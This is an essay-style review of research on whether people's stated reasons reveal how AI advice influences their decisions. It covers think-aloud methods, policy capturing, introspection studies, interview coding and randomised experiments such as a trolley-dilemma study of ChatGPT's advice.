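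Thinking aloud can help on some tasks and hurt on others even when its average effect is near zero. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, had 24 students do four tasks, and compared those who thought aloud on a task with those who did it silently. Thinking aloud made no significant difference to accuracy on anagrams or visual pattern puzzles. It lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points when students added three-digit numbers in their heads. Ericsson and Simon could explain this, because talking competes with holding partial sums in memory. But it raised accuracy by 20 points when students chose the better of two simple gambles, a task that seemed to meet every requirement for safe thinking aloud. Each of these figures rests on only six students per condition, though each student solved 45 problems. Russo and colleagues concluded that researchers should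 test for such effects in each task and not rely on a theory to rule them out.

Finding no significant difference is also weaker evidence than it sounds, since a small study can easily miss a real effect. Godfroid and Spino (2015), in *Reconceptualizing Reactivity of Think‐Alouds and Eye Tracking*, therefore used equivalence tests to check whether any effect was too small to matter. They had advanced learners of English read short English texts, 28 while thinking aloud and 46 silently. Thinking aloud did not affect how well the learners understood the texts, but it slightly improved their recognition of new words.

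Recent results are mostly reassuring. In *Tell Us What You Really Think* (2023), 201 people took a test of questions with tempting wrong answers, and thinking aloud did not disrupt their performance. The recordings also showed that most people who answered correctly had stopped to reflect but some had not, which the scores did not show. Similarly, two nurses could both move from 40 to 50, one after thinking about the holiday and the other after thinking only "split the difference". Choi and Arguello (2026), in *The Effects of Thinking Aloud on Participants during Search and Sensemaking*, found no evidence that thinking aloud affects people with a small working memory differently when they search for information.

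Asking for reports just after the decision would avoid interfering with it, but the reports seem to be worse. Russo and colleagues also had students report their thoughts immediately after each problem, and found substantial forgetting or invention in all four tasks. They judged this by comparing the reports with the think-aloud records, which are an imperfect standard. *Talk It Out* (2025), a preliminary comparison using complex verbal test questions, also found that reports made during the task were richer and more authentic.

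Of the tasks Russo and colleagues used, choosing between gambles is the most like deciding whether to take advice, and it is also the one in which thinking aloud helped people most. Thinking aloud about an AI's advice might therefore make people use it more carefully. Researchers can check this by giving the same advice to a silent group and comparing how much each group changes its answers.

### Four conditions for a fair question

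In *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), Newell and Shanks set out four criteria for judging whether a question like "Why did you follow the AI?" gives people a fair chance to show what they know: reliability, relevance, immediacy and sensitivity.

A reliable question gets answers that don't depend on things that didn't affect the decision, such as a wish to look sensible. "Why did you follow the AI?" does poorly by this standard. A nurse who worries about seeming gullible would rather credit a good explanation than admit that she chose an answer halfway between her own and the AI's. The wording also presupposes that she followed the AI.

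Relevance means asking about the information the person used. Newell and Shanks think the question about position in the stocking study failed this test. Shoppers usually looked at the pairs from left to right. If each shopper preferred the current pair whenever it seemed no worse than the last, she would end up with the pair on the far right, even though she had compared only quality. Asking her about position would be like asking someone who viewed flats all week and chose Thursday's whether the day had influenced her. Similarly, the nurse may have averaged the AI's figure with her own, as she would have with a colleague's. A question about the AI would then not be about the rule she used.

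This may show that the shoppers were not ignorant of their own thinking. But if a designer asked users whether the layout of an AI's advice matters, every user could honestly say no, and the designer could still be wrong to conclude that it doesn't.

To meet the criterion of immediacy, researchers should ask people what moved them during the decision, if asking doesn't disturb it, or as soon as possible afterwards. Newell and Shanks describe a 2006 study by Lagnado and colleagues in which people learned to predict an outcome from several clues and rated their reliance on each clue after every prediction. The ratings correlated strongly with the weights the researchers estimated from the predictions, and a further experiment found that making the ratings did not affect accuracy. A study of AI advice could easily include similar ratings, but it would need its own check that making them doesn't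 change how much people rely on the advice.

Sensitivity means that people should have the same prompts in front of them when they answer as when they decided, to help them remember. An end-of-study questionnaire that mentions only "the AI" gives the nurse almost nothing to help her remember her decision. A better time to ask what she was thinking when she settled on 50 is right after she enters it, while her first figure, the AI's 60 and the explanation are still on the screen.

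If a question fails these criteria, neither wrong nor plausible answers are good evidence about whether people have insight. Researchers who quote participants' reasons can easily overlook this when the answers are plausible.

In a comment published alongside the review, the philosopher Louise Antony added an argument on the same side. She argued that because the stockings were identical, no shopper had a good reason for her choice, and any reason she gave was bound to be wrong. Antony compared the study to testing people's colour vision in dim light. She admitted that a fair test is hard to design, because the researcher would have to know someone's real reason in advance. Her argument may give only limited reassurance about AI advice, which has the most room to change a decision when the person has only weak grounds either way.

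Bernacer and colleagues objected that Newell and Shanks had left out habits. A pianist who improvises decides to play but does not consciously choose each note, although she can take back control at any moment. A radiologist who has used the same software for years may dismiss its false alarms similarly. Baumeister, Vohs and Masicampo thought that conscious and unconscious processes probably both contribute to nearly all behaviour, and that psychologists should study how they work together. In their reply, Newell and Shanks rejected the assumption that decisions are unconscious until someone proves otherwise, and continued to define awareness as what people can report under careful questioning.

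### Policy capturing and the scoring of self-insight

Researchers usually score a person's account of how she decides through policy capturing. They collect many of her decisions, estimate how much weight each piece of information carried, and compare those estimates with her account.

Suppose the nurse makes 160 forecasts with the AI's help. Four things about the advice vary from day to day, each of them either present or absent, and every combination comes up equally often. A regression finds the equation that best predicts her weight of advice on each day:

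$$\text{weight of advice} = 0.25 + 0.29\,C + 0.15\,R + 0.05\,E + 0.01\,H$$

Here C is 1 if the AI reports high confidence, R is 1 if its last forecast was right, E is 1 if it gives an explanation, and H is 1 if its figure is higher than hers. Each is 0 otherwise. On a day when C and E are 1 and R and H are 0, the predicted weight is 0.25 + 0.29 + 0.05, or 0.59. Because the four variables vary independently, the 0.05 is her average weight on days with an explanation minus her average on days without one.

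The researcher then asks her to divide 100 points among the four according to how much each affected her.

| Feature of the advice | Fitted weight | Points she gives |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 0.29 | 30 |
| Last forecast right | 0.15 | 15 |
| Explanation | 0.05 | 50 |
| Higher than her figure | 0.01 | 5 |

Researchers usually score self-insight as the correlation between the two columns, which here is only about 0.14, even though she made just one large mistake. If she had given 50 points to confidence and 30 to the explanation, the correlation would have been 0.79. With so few features, a single answer can greatly change one person's score.

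Scores in real studies have often been low. Newell and Shanks cite a 1972 study of 13 stockbrokers in which the correlation was only 0.34. For a long time, psychologists took such results as evidence that even experts don't know how they make their judgements.

In another comment on the review, Rakow pointed out that these studies try to recover a person's policy twice, once by fitting a model to the decisions and once by asking the person. Either attempt could fail, so a mismatch doesn't necessarily show poor self-insight.

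The model can be wrong because people don't always add up weighted pieces of information. The nurse may look at the explanation only when the AI's confidence is low, and on those days it raises the weight she gives the advice by 0.10. Averaged over all days, that gives the 0.05 in the equation. She could then truthfully say that the explanation often mattered a lot, but the regression would make her report look wrong. Models also work poorly when someone treats two pieces of information as interchangeable and relies on one or the other from case to case.

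Asking a participant how much each factor mattered can also give a misleading answer. The fitted weights draw on 160 decisions, while she divides points among the factors only once, at the end. She may also think the question is about how much explanations ought to matter in forecasting. Other ways of asking are sometimes more accurate. Ikomi and Guion interviewed 19 flight instructors about how they made judgements, and for 12 of them, the policies they described predicted their judgements better than the fitted weights did.

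In studies published in 1989 and 1992, Reilly and Doherty asked participants to pick out their own policy from a set drawn as profiles of weights, rather than to give numbers. People did much better than the usual scores would suggest, and Reilly and Doherty wrote of an "astonishing degree of insight". Some participants had remembered the points they had given earlier, but doctors in a later study also performed well above chance when they chose from such a set ten months after making their decisions.

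Picking out one's own policy is easier than describing it. Someone who knows only that she cares an unusual amount about one thing can find her profile by looking for a single tall bar. The same participants got poor to moderate scores on the usual measures, and their fitted weights almost always predicted new judgements better than their stated weights did. They seem to have known more about their policies than they could put into numbers, but not enough for a researcher to rely on the numbers they gave.

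### Choosing homes and films

The strongest recent evidence for self-insight comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, a 2025 paper by Morris, Carlson and colleagues. They tried to fix a flaw in older research, which had assumed that everyone chooses by adding up weighted attributes. In five studies with 1,144 people in total, some participants made choices and reported how they had made them, while others watched those choices and guessed how they had been made.

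The choosers each made 100 choices between two options, shown in a table of nine attributes. In two studies the options were imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third the options were real films, and the choosers had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. They had to wait seven seconds before answering, which discouraged them from rushing.

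Morris and colleagues then fitted six models to each person's choices. In the fullest one, a person gives each option a value by multiplying every attribute by a weight and adding up the results:

$$\text{value} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_9x_9$$

The other five use shortcuts, alone or in combination. A person might decide on a single attribute, count every attribute she cares about equally, or note which option is better on each attribute but ignore by how much. The full model was the best fit for only 40% of people. The researchers tested the method on simulated choosers whose rules they already knew, and it identified the shortcuts correctly for more than 80% of them.

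After the last choice, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute. They also read a plain description of each shortcut and said whether they had used it. The average correlation between a person's reported and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. On a scale from −1 to 1, the reported weights were off by about 0.12 for homes and 0.21 for films. Participants identified their whole method correctly 35%, 36% and 47% of the time in the three studies, compared with one in six by chance.

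Some of this was easy, because about half the people choosing homes used a single attribute and could get a perfect correlation just by naming it. Leaving these people out lowers the averages only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People also knew more than which attributes they had ignored. For each person's three most heavily weighted attributes, the average correlations were 0.71, 0.80 and 0.42, still good for homes but unimpressive for films.

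Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the traits Morris and colleagues tested predicted it, including reasoning ability, attention and how much insight people believed they had. A researcher would therefore learn little about whose reasons to trust by asking people how well they know their own minds.

An accurate report could still come from inference, as Nisbett and Wilson had argued. To test this, Morris and colleagues paired new participants with earlier ones. These observers saw all 100 of their partner's choices, pressed the same buttons, and then answered the same questions about how their partner had chosen. They earned more money for more accurate answers, while the choosers did not. Even so, the observers' average correlations were lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. In the film study, choosers' reports explained about five times as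 much of the variation in the fitted weights as observers' reports did. Choosers were also better at identifying the whole method, though by a smaller margin.

This comparison is much tougher than Nisbett and Bellows's, in which observers answered only general questions. The participants also had a fairer task, because each reported on a pattern in 100 of her own decisions rather than on a difference between groups.

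Choosers may be more accurate than observers because they already know their own preferences, not because they watched themselves decide. Someone who has always hated small flats knows this before the first choice, while an observer has to work it out. Morris and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gap, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled their partner in background. They accept that neither result settles the matter. A more direct check would be to ask people in advance how much weight they give each feature, as Nisbett and Wilson suggested. Either kind of self-knowledge may be enough, though, for a researcher who only wants to know what swayed someone.

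The accuracy was higher than decision scientists expected. Morris and colleagues described the experiment with homes to 147 of them and asked them to predict the results. Their average guess for the correlation between reported and fitted weights was 0.44, and only three guessed as high as 0.80. The scientists were, however, almost exactly right about how many people would identify the whole method.

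### From homes to AI advice

The design of these studies probably helped people know how they had chosen, because a table on the screen labeled every attribute that could matter. Morris and colleagues suspect that people are less aware of less explicit influences. Some AI advice resembles their table, as when a loan officer sees an applicant's income and debts next to a predicted risk. But advice also has features that nobody lists, such as how fluent it sounds or whether the figure appears before the explanation. The results give little reason to expect people to notice how these features affect them.

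The choices were also numerous and unimportant. Radiologists and loan officers see AI advice repeatedly too, so the repetition is less of a problem. At first, repetition probably helps people report what moved them, by giving them a pattern to notice. Over years it could make this harder, if Ericsson and Simon are right that practised steps drop out of awareness. Higher stakes could make people pay more attention, but could also give them more reason to defend what they did.

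The researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it. They also excluded between 49 and 65 of the 300 people recruited for each of the three choice studies, for reasons such as failing comprehension questions or admitting to poor attention. People who use an AI system at work get no such instruction, and some of them are inattentive. Researchers could give the same instruction in a study of AI advice, but paying attention to how they decide may also change how people rely on the AI.

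The most serious limit is that nobody received advice. People choosing a home draw on preferences they have known for years, and they lose nothing by admitting that they care about the kitchen. People who receive advice have to judge how far it moved them from an answer they had or would have had, and they may not like to admit that a machine influenced them. A high correlation would not show that they can judge this, because it measures only whether people know which things mattered more, and someone who reported every weight at half its true size would still have a correlation of 1.

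A closer test would be to add an AI's recommendation to the table as a tenth row, next to the size of the home and the quality of the kitchen, and ask people afterwards how much weight they had given it. Matched observers who saw the same recommendations and choices could then estimate how much weight those people had given it.

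## The case for participants' own accounts in studies of AI advice

Researchers who interview people about AI advice mostly want to find out how people use a system, not to settle the debate about introspection. They often have good reason to ask, because a log can show that someone accepted a recommendation but not what she thought it meant. Problems usually arise later, when someone turns a remark from an interview into a claim about what causes people to rely on AI.

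### How much of the evidence is self-report

In their April 2026 review, Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of 22 studies collected participants' ratings as well as behavioural measures. Participants rated their confidence in eight studies, their trust in automation on a standard scale in five, and the mental demand of the task in five. The review included only studies that measured behaviour and used quantitative methods, so a study based on interviews alone could not have appeared.

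Some neighbouring fields rely much more on self-report. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025) reviewed research on whether eerily humanlike robots and virtual characters lose people's trust. It found 46 studies that relied on self-report alone, 14 of which also asked people what they would do, and only seven that used people's decisions or actions. Five of those seven used hypothetical scenarios or static depictions of the agent. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025) reviewed research on trust in robots and found that 23.5% of papers combined questionnaires with behavioural measures, while 8.8% relied mainly on self-reports such as interviews.

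Some researchers measure reliance by questionnaire. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a scale by Hou and colleagues that sorts AI use into reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative types. People who accept answers thoughtlessly seem poorly placed to report that they do so. Other researchers treat reliance as a kind of trust, which Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) call "behavioral trust" in *Not All Trust is the Same*. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (2024) describes the field as "rather chaotic and unstructured".

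Most of these ratings are not stated reasons. Someone who rates her confidence at 6 out of 7 has described a state of mind, not what caused her decision. Stated reasons come mainly from open questions, interviews and thinking aloud. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021) cites 11 studies that used these methods, some of which only added an open "why" question after a rating scale.

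Participants can also give their reasons as part of the task. Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, had 21 people manage an investment portfolio for an imaginary cautious 40-year-old. With one of the two AI assistants tested, participants first wrote down how they meant to change the portfolio and why, and the AI then inserted comments into their text. This gives researchers a rationale that those comments cannot have shaped, unlike one given in an interview afterwards.

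### From a remark to a finding

It is easiest to follow how a participant's remark leads to a published conclusion in a small study. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students for 60 to 75 minutes each. The students compared pairs of short explanations of electrical engineering topics, such as loop currents, with one explanation in each pair written by a human and the other by an AI. Some explanations were wrong. The students first saw the pairs without authorship labels, and later with correct or swapped labels. They thought aloud, picked the explanation they preferred and rated their confidence. They also talked about where they go for help with their studies.

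One student said he knew that AI makes mistakes, but "I can check it privately without anyone judging me", so he used it more than he thought he should. The research team transcribed remarks like this one, and two researchers separately labelled passages in every transcript with short codes. They began with a list that included trust, dependence and mental models, and added codes as they read. This student's remark might have received codes such as "privacy" and "fear of judgement". The two coders then met three times to settle their differences and group the codes into themes. They also looked for cases that went against the pattern.

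The resulting theme was that students trust a source because it is competent but rely on it because it is accessible, anonymous and not embarrassing to use. Students said they trusted teaching assistants but avoided asking them, and distrusted AI but used it heavily. In the discussion, Pal and colleagues turn this into a causal claim, that students overuse AI mainly because it is easy to reach and nobody knows they are asking, and less because they trust it. They then suggest AI tools that send students to a human for help.

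Each step is reasonable, but the final claim is broader than the first. The student made a causal claim about his own habits. The two coders' agreement on how to label it shows that they understood him in the same way, and the theme shows that other students said similar things. The claim in the discussion is about what makes students use AI, and supporting it would take evidence of what they would do if AI were less private or if asking a teaching assistant were less embarrassing.

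Pal and colleagues also never observed the reliance they explain. They took it from what students said about their lives outside the study. Relying on AI in this sense is also different from following its advice, since a student who turns to AI at 2 a.m. because nobody else is awake may still reject its answer. The paper doesn't print the interview questions, so readers can't tell whether students brought up the fear of judgement themselves.

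The students may well be right about privacy, since it is a noticeable and plausible cause, and even Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report such causes accurately. But the interviews alone don't establish that the students are right.

### What accounts reveal

An earlier study makes a better case for using participants' own accounts. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) studied 26 people, most of them highly educated and familiar with machine learning. Half judged from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other half guessed people's professions from their online biographies. Everyone judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with an AI's predictions, ten of which were right.

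The AI's predictions came with one of two kinds of explanation. Feature-based explanations showed how much each fact or word contributed to the prediction. Example-based explanations showed two similar cases, with the AI's prediction and the correct answer for each. Participants thought aloud in the second round, and the researcher prompted them if they went quiet. An interview afterwards included the question "How did you reason with AI prediction and explanations?"

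Two researchers coded what happened in each decision without knowing whether it was correct. This was sensible, because a coder who knew that the AI had misled someone might read carelessness into an ordinary remark. Chen and colleagues identified three routes by which people came to override the AI: a strong hunch about the answer, disagreement with something in the explanation, or a sign that the AI was unreliable on that case.

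Participants' own accounts can reveal strategies that researchers hadn't thought to test. Some participants combined a person's age, education and job to infer a career stage, which was not in the profile, and then faulted the AI for giving age too little weight. Another switched from "psychologist" to "teacher" because one of the examples showed that an organisation in a biography was connected with teaching. A record of final answers would not have shown that reason.

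Participants' accounts also show how they understood the advice. In one case, the AI predicted that someone was a professor but highlighted medical words in the biography. The participant decided that the person could be a professor of medicine and accepted the prediction. In a think-aloud study, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), nine of 16 participants thought ChatGPT's responses described, at least to some extent, how it had reached its answers. Such explanations often don't reflect that process. Researchers would have missed this misunderstanding if they had looked only at whether people accepted the answers.

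Talking to participants can also reveal that they understood the study differently from the researchers. Chen and colleagues ran a pilot with five people to check whether the instructions were clear and whether repeating the cases seemed odd. The participants often didn't recognise the repeated cases or couldn't recall their first answers. This mattered because people who remembered their answers might have just repeated them. Grassi and colleagues learned only when they questioned participants afterwards that some had thought the swapped photographs were part of the experiment.

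Finally, people's accounts show what they are prepared to defend. One participant said they ignored the AI's prediction about a truck driver because drivers who haul private goods are paid well. That belief may or may not have caused the decision, but a supervisor could check whether those drivers are paid well. The student who said he used AI more than he thought he should was describing a habit he would not defend, which a teacher might want to know.

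The accounts in this study also matched what people did. Participants often said they doubted the AI when it had been wrong about both of the similar examples. Across both tasks, when participants had been right on their own and the AI was wrong, they kept the right answer 13 times out of 15 if the AI had also been wrong about both examples, and 11 times out of 23 otherwise. Feature-based explanations could also contain a warning sign, with features pointing about equally in both directions, but few participants mentioned it. The sign seems to have made no difference, since participants kept the right answer 6 times out of 14 with it and 7 times out of 17 without it.

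We would expect this if people mentioned the sign that influenced them and said little about the one that didn't. But the numbers are small, some observations come from the same people, and nobody assigned the signs at random. The AI may also have failed on both examples mainly in cases that people found easy. Chen and colleagues warn that thinking aloud cannot isolate causes, but they conclude that example-based explanations helped because these disrupted people's intuition less.

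Participants were less reliable about which explanations helped them. Eleven preferred the feature-based kind, but seven of those did better with examples. With only eight decisions per kind of explanation, luck may account for some of this. The result is still a reason not to choose a design just because people say they like it.

### Turning a theme into an experiment

Kim and colleagues used their think-aloud study to generate hypotheses and then tested them on other people. In the first study, 16 people used ChatGPT to answer three questions each, such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. The researcher asked them to "try to say everything that comes to your mind". From the participants' remarks and interviews, the team identified three features that seemed to affect reliance: explanations, sources, and inconsistencies within or between responses.

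In the experiment, 308 people each answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictional AI called Theta. The researchers prepared Theta's responses in advance and randomly varied whether each response was right, whether it included an explanation, and whether it included links to sources. This table shows how often participants gave the same answer as the AI.

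| Response contained | Agreement when the AI was right | Agreement when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People often agreed with wrong answers partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. This choice of questions doesn't matter for comparisons down a column, which show the effect of adding an explanation or sources.

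One participant in the first study said that the more explanation ChatGPT gave, the more they could rely on the answer. The experiment confirmed that explanations increase reliance, so the participant gave a good account of the cause. It was still a poor reason to rely on the answers, because explanations increased agreement with wrong answers as well as right ones.

The result for sources was more encouraging. In the first study, participants reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT gave a wrong one, and they had checked sources in seven of those cases. In the experiment, sources lowered agreement with wrong answers and seemed to raise it with right ones. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant. However, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link, and some wrote that an answer seemed more credible just because it came with sources, which is a different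 reason from having checked them.

The evidence on inconsistencies is weaker because the researchers did not vary them. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the contradictory responses and 83.3% of the other wrong responses with explanations. But only three questions had contradictions, and people may have found those wrong answers less believable anyway. A better test would compare responses to the same explanation with and without a contradiction.

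The experiment could also test only what the researchers had taken from the first study. Answers with explanations are longer, and participants wrote that one-sentence answers felt incomplete. Length alone may therefore account for some of the effect that people attributed to explanations.

### Counting mentions

The reason people give most often isn't necessarily the one that influenced them most. At the end of Kim and colleagues' experiment, 45 people wrote that they had departed from the AI's answer when it conflicted with the sources, 29 mentioned missing sources, 28 missing explanations, and 19 contradictions in the response. But agreement with wrong answers was about 14 percentage points lower when the explanation contradicted itself, and only 10 points lower when the researchers added sources to a bare answer.

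The counts also depend on who had the chance to notice each problem. Participants saw contradictory responses only 155 times, so at least half of them never saw one. Only 119 people opened a link, and most conflicts with sources would have been hard to find without doing so. A count therefore combines how many people came across a problem, how much it influenced them, and how easily they could put it into words.

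The researchers who collect these accounts recommend using them to find possible causes, not to measure how strong those causes are. Kim and colleagues say this about their 16 interviews, and ran the experiment to measure the effects. Chen and colleagues likewise caution against ranking their three routes by impact. Reporting how many people could have given each reason would also help, as would comparing what participants wrote with what they did. For example, researchers could check click records to see whether participants who cited a conflict with the sources had opened any of them.

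### Prompts that suggest the answer

In the second half of their think-aloud study, Kim and colleagues had participants repeat the questions with a list of suggested follow-up requests, including one for "an explanation with supporting sources". ChatGPT provided sources in 17 of 48 cases in the first half and 30 of 47 in the second. So some of the evidence that people use sources came from participants whom the researchers had just reminded to ask for them. When participants were quiet, the researcher could also ask, "What would help you gain more confidence in your answer?" This wording implies that something would help, and sources are an obvious answer.

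The study's design partly deals with this problem. Participants first worked without the suggestions, so the researchers could see what they did unprompted. The paper also prints the questions and the full list. Ericsson and Simon's advice about prompting suggests going further and separately reporting the reasons participants gave before anyone asked.

Researchers can also test whether questioning participants changes their behaviour. Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning trust in AI research*, gave 149 people a short or long trust questionnaire before either the first or the second block of an AI-assisted task. Neither the timing nor the length affected how often they agreed with the AI or how long they took. This is reassuring about trust questionnaires, but asking people for their reasons could still affect their behaviour, since having to justify a decision can change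 it.

### Wanting to look reasonable

People may describe, or even adopt, habits that make them look careful. In Kim and colleagues' first study, held over video calls, participants checked the sources in 63.8% of the cases where there were any. In the online experiment, with no researcher watching, the figure was 25.8%. Kim and colleagues cite this as an example of how thinking aloud can change behaviour. The studies differed in other ways, and people who had just asked ChatGPT for sources were probably more inclined to read them. But it would be risky to estimate how often people check AI answers from what they do on a call with a researcher.

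The usual way to check whether people are candid is to compare what they say with records made when nobody is watching, as the experiment allowed. Interviewers can also consider whether an answer flatters the speaker. The student who admitted to using AI too much had little to gain by saying so, which makes his remark more believable than a claim that he always checks its answers. Pal and colleagues repeated a few comparisons to see whether students chose consistently, but consistent choices do not show that the students were candid.

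### Asking only some of the participants

If researchers ask only people who followed the advice why they did, they can't tell whether people who rejected it had noticed the same things. Kim and colleagues' final questionnaire had the reverse problem, because it asked for a reason only "If you submitted a final answer different from Theta's answer". Some people may have seen a conflict with the sources and agreed with the AI anyway, but the questionnaire didn't prompt them to mention it.

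Chen and colleagues recorded what people said about every decision they made with the AI. In the biography task, participants with feature-based explanations gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one ten times. In four of those cases, they followed the AI even though they had disagreed with the explanation, for instance because the highlighted words seemed meaningless. If the researchers had asked only people who overrode the AI, disagreeing with the explanation might have looked like a reliable cause of overriding it.

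Researchers can ask every participant the same question about the same decision, then compare how often each reason comes up among those who followed the advice and those who did not. Even if the groups clearly differ, the decision may have led to the reason rather than the other way around. A nurse who has already decided to keep her own estimate may look for a flaw in the AI's explanation, find one, and sincerely give it as her reason.

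## Experiments that change one feature of the advice

If people can make a decision first and come up with a reason for it afterwards, researchers need a way to establish which came first. Experiments do this by randomly assigning what each person sees. Researchers who favour this approach think of influence as an effect on decisions, so they look for it in what people decide.

An experiment can show what people much like the nurse do when the AI's explanation is missing, but it can't show what estimate she herself would have given without it.

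### Average effects and factorial designs

Suppose 200 nurses forecast the number of patients tomorrow with an AI's help, and a coin flip decides whether each nurse sees an explanation. The final forecasts average 50 patients among nurses who see one and 47 among the rest, so the estimated average effect of the explanation is 3 patients. Experienced nurses, tired nurses and nurses who always move halfway toward a second opinion are about equally common in both groups, so the difference comes either from the explanation or from luck in the coin flips. A confidence interval shows how much of the difference could be due to luck.

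The comparison would show the same average effect of 3 whether the explanation moved every nurse by 3 or moved one nurse in ten by 30 and had no effect on the others.

In a factorial design, researchers vary several features at once, in every combination. With 200 nurses, they might vary both whether the AI gives an explanation and whether it reports high or low confidence, which makes four groups of 50. To estimate the effect of the explanation, they compare the 100 nurses who saw one with the 100 who didn't. To estimate the effect of confidence, they compare the 100 who saw high confidence with the 100 who saw low confidence. Two separate experiments would need 400 nurses for the same precision. Researchers can also test whether an explanation matters more when the AI reports low confidence, which they call an interaction. Kim and colleagues used a factorial design in their experiment with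 the fictional AI Theta.

### Why the advice has to point both ways

An explanation can change people's answers without making the advice more influential. Suppose the AI's explanation mentions last winter's flu outbreak, and any reminder of it makes nurses add 5 patients to be safe. The AI forecasts 60 patients for half the nurses and 20 for the other half, and their average final estimates are these:

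| | AI says 60 | AI says 20 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Explanation | 55 | 35 | 20 |

The explanation raised nurses' estimates both when the AI forecast 60 and when it forecast 20, and in the second case it moved them further from the advice. It did not change the pull of the advice, which is the difference between the two columns. A researcher who had tested only the forecast of 60 would have seen estimates rise from 50 to 55 and wrongly concluded that the explanation made the AI more persuasive.

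Advice can also have more influence in one direction than the other. In *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures*, a 2026 study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, people's moral judgements moved toward an AI's advice, and moved more when the advice appealed to duties than when it appealed to the best overall outcome. An experiment that used only one kind of advice would have overestimated or underestimated the influence of AI advice in general.

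### A trolley dilemma with and without arguments

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, varied both the direction of the advice and the reasons for it. They wanted to test whether people follow a chatbot's moral advice because the chatbot can give reasons for it. Their 1,269 participants judged whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge into the path of a runaway trolley, killing him, to stop it from killing five people.

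Before answering, each participant read a question about whether to sacrifice one life to save five, along with a reply. In December 2022, ChatGPT had generated replies both for and against the sacrifice. Krügel and colleagues picked one of each, both with a sentence of clear advice and several sentences of argument. They deleted the argument for about half the participants, leaving only the advice. They also told some participants that the reply came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral advisor. There were eight groups, which differed in whether the advice favored the sacrifice, whether it included an argument, and which source participants were told it came from.

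| Source and form of the advice | Said pushing is right, advised for | Said pushing is right, advised against | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% | 43 |
| ChatGPT, without argument | 77% | 23% | 54 |
| Moral advisor, with argument | 75% | 18% | 57 |
| Moral advisor, without argument | 78% | 19% | 59 |

The advice had a very large effect in every row. Nobody answered before seeing the advice, so nobody had committed to a view they might want to defend. But every group received advice, so the figures don't show whether advice for or against pushing had the larger effect. If 30% of people would endorse pushing without advice, ChatGPT's bare advice in favour moved a net 47% of people and its advice against moved only 7%.

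For ChatGPT, the argument's contribution to the pull of the advice is

$$(70 - 27) - (77 - 23) = 43 - 54 = -11 \text{ points}$$

The advice had slightly less influence when it came with an argument. Krügel and colleagues tested the two directions of advice separately, found neither difference significant (70% against 77%, and 27% against 23%), and concluded that reasoned advice influences people no more than unreasoned advice.

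### What the null result rules out

A result that isn't significant can mean that an effect is tiny or that the study was too small to find it. An interval around the −11 helps to tell these apart. The published totals imply that the four ChatGPT groups had roughly 178, 154, 168 and 147 people, if the researchers split the arguments evenly between directions. The standard error is then about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{178} + \frac{0.27 \times 0.73}{154} + \frac{0.77 \times 0.23}{168} + \frac{0.23 \times 0.77}{147}} \approx 0.069$$

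or 6.9 points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval from about −24 to +2 points.

This is good evidence that ChatGPT's influence didn't come from its arguments, because an increase of even 5 points from the arguments would fall outside the interval. It doesn't show that the arguments had no effect, since they may have reduced ChatGPT's influence by 20 points, perhaps by giving people something to disagree with.

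For the moral advisor, the same calculation gives −2 points, with an interval from about −15 to +11, so a moderate boost is still possible. Averaging over the two labels, which uses all 1,269 people, gives about −6 points, with an interval from about −16 to +3.

The claim that ChatGPT was about as influential as the moral advisor is less well supported. Averaged over the two forms, the difference between advice for and against was 48.5 points for ChatGPT and 58 for the moral advisor. The interval for that 9.5-point gap runs from almost zero to about 19 points. Krügel and colleagues found no significant difference, but they again tested advice for and advice against separately, which makes a difference in overall influence harder to detect.

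They also analysed only people who could correctly say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. They had planned this in advance, but excluding people this way can undo some of the benefit of random assignment. Among those who passed, 681 had been advised to push and 588 had been advised not to. If each participant was equally likely to get either kind of advice, a split this uneven would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, so people may have failed the checks more often after one kind of advice. Someone who can't recall the advice was probably not much influenced by it, so leaving such people out makes the advice look more influential than it was for everyone who saw it.

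### Plausible advice that people did not follow more

After participants had made their judgement, Krügel and colleagues asked them to rate how plausible the advice was, from 0 to 6. Participants found advice more plausible when it came with an argument, both from ChatGPT (an average of 3.95 with an argument and 3.29 without) and from the moral advisor (3.76 and 3.12). But they did not follow the advice more often when it came with an argument.

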